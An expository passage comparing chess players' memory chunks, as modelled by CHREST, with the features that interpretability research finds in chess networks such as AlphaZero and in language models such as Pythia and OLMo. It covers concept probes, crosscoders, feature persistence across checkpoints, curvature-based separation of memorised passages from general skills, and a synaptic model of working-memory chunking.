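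CHREST processes one small area of the board at a time, so it mostly stores pieces that stand close together. A chess transformer can relate distant pieces from the start because every layer has access to the whole board. This may be one reason features in Leela and Maia-3 so often link pieces across the board, while the master's chunks mostly joined neighbours. A network has a limited number of neurons and weights, but nothing in its training resembles the tight limit of short-term memory.

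Chunks and features also differ in what keeps them separate. A discrimination net stores each chunk at its own branch. A language model's training rewards good predictions but usually doesn't reward using few features at once. Researchers apply that reward later, when they train a separate sparse autoencoder. Wu similarly argues that learning to associate each part of a sentence with the others does not guarantee that distinct entities will form inside a model.

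The autoencoder doesn't create all the sparsity, however. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks represented rare features as separate but overlapping directions even though training didn't penalize activity, and Tigges and colleagues could remove most of a model's neuron activations with little harm to its performance. The network may well contain sparse structure, but the autoencoder's settings influence how a researcher divides it up.

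### What AlphaZero learned, and when

McGrath and colleagues trained probes on AlphaZero's activations at many points in training and in each of its 20 blocks of layers. They used the probes to test for concepts that people had already defined, such as whether a player is in check or how freely the pieces can move. Many of these definitions came from the chess engine Stockfish. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about training step 32,000. After that, their accuracy rose rapidly with depth through the first ten blocks or so.

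A probe can succeed even if the network makes no use of the concept. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, $v$, from the values of several concepts:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_0)$$

Here $c_1$ might be the difference in material and $c_2$ the difference in mobility. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). A large weight $w_1$ means that AlphaZero's evaluation closely follows material, but it does not show that the network calculates its evaluation that way.

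| Training step | What McGrath and colleagues observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | All first moves are about equally likely, and no concept helps predict the evaluation |
| 2,000 | Material and control of space begin to help |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to help, and become much more important from about 32,000 |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopts standard opening moves |
| After 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces are close to those in chess books |

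Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He thought the version at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it evaluated material better. At 64,000 and 128,000 steps, he saw better evaluation of attacks on the king.

Like AlphaZero, human beginners learn the values of the pieces early, so the order of learning is partly similar. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and gradually narrowed its choice. In the earliest recorded games, however, human players overwhelmingly preferred to move the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became popular later.

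McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits. AlphaZero's fell from 4.32 bits (equivalent to 20 equally likely moves) to 2.86 (about seven). In human games it rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 (little more than one move) to 1.87 in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century (between three and four).

This comparison is loose because it matches one program's training with centuries of games by fairly expert players. AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner, which the human record mostly leaves out. A closer comparison would be with individual children, followed from their first games.

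Most of these concepts are also poor proxies for chunks, because a chunk is a group of pieces that a player could put back on a board, while king safety and mobility are judgements about a position. McGrath and colleagues also searched the activations for patterns without choosing concepts in advance, but they could not explain most of the patterns they found in later layers.

### Features across the checkpoints of a language model

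More recent studies track features instead of concepts researchers chose beforehand. Many use Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published 154 saved versions, or *checkpoints*, of each model, from training step 0 to step 143,000.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, compared 32 checkpoints using a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that reads several versions of a network at once. If $a^\theta(x)$ is the activity of checkpoint $\theta$ on input $x$, the crosscoder computes

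$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\,a^\theta(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^\theta_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. All the checkpoints share one list of feature strengths, $f(x)$, but each has its own directions in $W^\theta_{\text{dec}}$. The sparsity penalty shrinks a feature's direction almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature does not help with the reconstruction. Researchers can therefore follow a feature's development by measuring the length of its direction at each checkpoint.

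Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Before that, the model mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which.

Once formed, most features persisted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is a high share because Ge and colleagues chose many checkpoints from early in training. Even a feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would appear in only about two thirds of them.

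More complex features tended to peak later. Features that depend on the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that recognise a repeated sequence or depend on wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But when another language model rated 100 features for complexity, the correlation between rating and peak time was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

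In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied what such features represent by using crosscoders on three models with about a billion weights each. They picked out the features that most affected grammatical agreement, as in "the dogs run". The accuracy of one model, Pythia, rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. At 1 billion tokens, its important features included detectors for the word "woman" and for fragments such as "-ans". By 4 billion, they included one for plural nouns that refer to people.

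Features kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features from early in training often worked in only one language, and some later features covered several. Bayazit and colleagues labelled many of these features by hand and found the early ones harder to interpret, so part of the apparent shift towards abstraction could come from the labelling.

If the trend is real, the features that matter for grammar shift from particular words to classes of words. This is almost the opposite of how a chunk grows in EPAM, where it becomes larger and more specific. Templates develop more like these features, because CHREST creates a slot after it has learned several specific versions of a formation.

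### Do a few early features hold the rest together?

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features that were active on the same tokens. The rate at which new features appeared fell about fortyfold within the first 1,000 steps. Of the about 50 long-lasting features they found in each model, 73% were already present at step 1,000 in the smaller model and 59% in the larger.

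The definition of a long-lasting feature partly explains this early start. A feature had to be stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, which rules out any that first appeared after step 40,000. But it didn't have to be present by step 1,000, so the 73% and 59% are still informative. About a third of the long-lasting features were weakly active before training began, which suggests that training sometimes strengthens an accidental pattern instead of building one from nothing.

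Removing all the long-lasting features from the smaller model raised its loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of equally broad but less persistent features, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. In the larger model, the increases were 0.52 and 0.14, and the ranges were well apart. Much of the effect came from features that track the boundaries between bytes of text, which is more like low-level text processing than representing concepts.

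The inputs a feature responds to also settled much earlier than its direction. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the directions of the long-lasting features in the smaller model with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as removing the features did. A network can therefore learn early when to use a unit, while what the unit contributes to later layers keeps changing for most of training. CHREST also changes both the tests that lead to a chunk and the chunk's contents, but in separate steps.

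### General patterns and memorised cases

Chess players remember both general patterns and individual games. Chase and Simon's master recognised some of the published positions, though this barely improved his recall. Language models can also reproduce passages from their training data, and recent studies have tried to separate this ability from more general ones in the models' weights.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction. Suppose a general skill uses a direction with a curvature of 2 for each of 1,000 examples, and reciting one passage uses another direction with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the other 999 examples. The average curvature is 2 for the general direction and only 0.1 for the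 memorised one. Directions with low average curvature should therefore contain more of what the model has memorised.

Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of each component of a weight table as $\lambda_i\mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the incoming activations vary along one direction and $\lambda_i$ does the same for the gradients on the output side. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, they kept the components with the highest products, up to 60% of the total, and removed the rest.

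| Ability | Share of original performance after the edit |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering questions from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit did some general damage, since the model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, but it harmed some abilities much more than others. In one word problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model might have memorised sums, or it might need precise but rarely used directions to calculate them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

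The edit impaired recall of rare facts more than recall of common ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest city in a country hardly changed. A chunk may be more like a common fact than a recited passage, because it stores particular pieces on particular squares but is useful in thousands of games. Researchers could test this by making the same edit to a chess network. If the network lost its memorised openings but still handled castled kings and pawn chains well, those formations would belong with its shared structure.

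Merullo and colleagues also trained an image network on photographs of which 10% had random labels. After the edit, the network gave the random label for 3.5% of the randomly labelled photographs, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. The network had apparently kept general knowledge that its memorised answers were overriding. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) similarly reports that networks which memorise their training data often retain an ability to generalise in one or more layers, even when their answers no longer show it.

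The separation is sometimes less clean. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, added 500 images of random noise with random labels to a standard set of small photographs. When they kept only the 45 or so highest-curvature directions in a network's first layer, the network classified the photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise rose together as they kept more directions, so they could not lower one without lowering the other.

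In a later layer of another network, which had learned from photographs with some wrong labels, the separation was clearer when researchers measured curvature on only correctly labelled photographs than on a sample of all the photographs. That limits the method, because someone looking for memorised cases may not know in advance which labels are correct. It also means that whether part of a network counts as "memorised" or "shared" depends partly on which examples a researcher averages over.

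### When single cases stick

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that memorisation begins early in training, although one might expect gradient descent to learn general patterns first because thousands of examples support each one. They counted a passage as memorised if the finished model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

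In the Pythia model with a billion weights, the loss on memorised passages that appeared more than five times in the training data had begun to separate from the loss on other passages by step 256. For rarer memorised passages, this happened by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages. Its performance on basic grammar levelled off at about the same time. Memorised prose also contains ordinary grammar and common phrases, so learning the passages and learning the language must have overlapped.

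Eichin and colleagues then simulated further training updates at saved checkpoints. They measured how closely the update from a passage matched the direction that would improve the model's prediction of that passage, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The averages were between 0.3 and 0.4 for frequent memorised passages, about 0.25 for rare memorised passages and about 0.18 for passages the model did not memorise.

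Updates from other text tended to undo what the model had learned about frequent passages, which may be why those passages needed repetition. These updates had little average effect on the rare passages, but Eichin and colleagues chose those passages because the model had memorised them. Updates from other text may undo what a model learns about most passages it sees only once or twice.

Programs that simulate chess memory are much less prone to this kind of forgetting. CHREST changes only the part of its net that a new position reaches, so learning about one opening leaves most chunks from other openings alone. A neural network stores everything in the same weights, so training on each new batch can weaken what it learned from earlier ones.

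### Groups that form on the spot

People can also group things they have never seen together, as Gobet and Simon's players did on random boards. CHREST learns new chunks too slowly to explain groups that form during a five-second look.

*Synaptic Theory of Chunking in Working Memory* (Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks, 2026) proposes a mechanism based on temporary changes in synapses, the connections between neurons. In the simulation, a cluster of neurons represents each item. Activity briefly strengthens the connections within a cluster, so the cluster can become active again after a short silence. Only about four clusters can take turns becoming active, and if there are more, some drop out.

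The model gets around the limit with extra clusters that control the others:

1. Three items arrive, and then there is a short pause.
2. During the pause, a chunking cluster becomes active and suppresses those three items, which leaves room for more.
3. Three more items arrive, and after another pause a second chunking cluster suppresses them.
4. To recall the first group, the network switches off the first chunking cluster. The three items become active again because their connections are still slightly stronger than usual.

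The simulated network could recall all six items when they arrived with a pause, but only four without one. Groups can also combine into larger groups. If the basic limit is $C$ items, Zhong and colleagues calculate that this raises the maximum to $2^{C-1}$, or eight items when $C$ is four. Frey and Adesman's chess slides may be a parallel, since players remembered more when related pieces appeared a few at a time. But the pauses may not have caused the improvement, because the pieces shown together were also related in the game.

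Zhong and colleagues report support for the model from recordings of single neurons in people with epilepsy and from memory experiments with words. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which chunking reduced activity in areas that process raw input and increased it in areas for higher-level representations. These results fit the model, but imaging that averages over whole regions can't show whether special chunking neurons exist.

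In its published assessment of the paper, the journal *eLife* judged the mathematical argument solid but the biological grounding incomplete, partly because the researchers built many parts of the mechanism in by hand. The temporary strengthening also fades within tens of seconds, so the model may help explain the groups that players improvise on a random board, but not how a castled king becomes a chunk that lasts for years.

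Once training is over, a chess network's weights stay fixed and only its activations vary with the input. In the *Increasing Skill Level* experiment, for example, changing one input made Maia-3 imitate stronger players. If a network groups unfamiliar pieces on the spot, it must do so through its activations alone.

### Could the same regularities produce the same units?

These differences in procedure may matter less than they seem to. Castled kings and pawn chains are common because the rules and aims of chess favour them, so any good learner might end up representing them. Wu and colleagues suggest more generally that regularities in natural data drive different AI models towards similar representations. They cite evidence that networks of different designs and sizes learn similar representations, especially when large. Their reflection hypothesis extends this comparison to human perception.

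AlphaZero gives the argument some support. It was trained without human games, so copying from people can't explain why probes could recover many human concepts from its activations, or why its piece values ended up close to the conventional ones. In this case, though, the player and the network share the rules of chess rather than a set of games.

The resemblance also has limits. As AlphaZero became stronger, its representation of threats became more like Stockfish's, then less like it. Different training runs could also lead to different move preferences. In a position from the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two others gave a different reply a probability between 85% and 90%. Many experts consider the two replies equally good. The networks might still have had similar features despite these different preferences.

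*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. The researchers tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn some of AlphaZero's concepts from example positions. AlphaZero learned from its own games, so its extra concepts could reflect different data, and they do not rule out the idea that players and networks reach the same units.

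This flexibility weakens the argument. If both similarities and differences between the units can be attributed to the data, no result could count against it. For a fair test, researchers have to give both learners the same games and state in advance what each should learn.

CHREST stores a formation because it recurs, whether or not it affects the game. A network trained to choose moves gains little from representing a common formation that never changes which move is best. To test how the purpose of learning matters, researchers could select two formations that are equally frequent in a set of games, only one of which affects the choice of move. They could then use those games to train CHREST, a network that chooses moves, and a network that rebuilds boards, like Nagy and colleagues' network.

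If shared regularities are enough to form a unit, all three learners should develop one for each formation. The networks' units should recur when researchers retrain both the network and the autoencoder, and be absent from untrained copies. If the network that chooses moves represents only the useful formation while the other two learners represent both, then what a system learns to do shapes its units as much as the games it learns from do.
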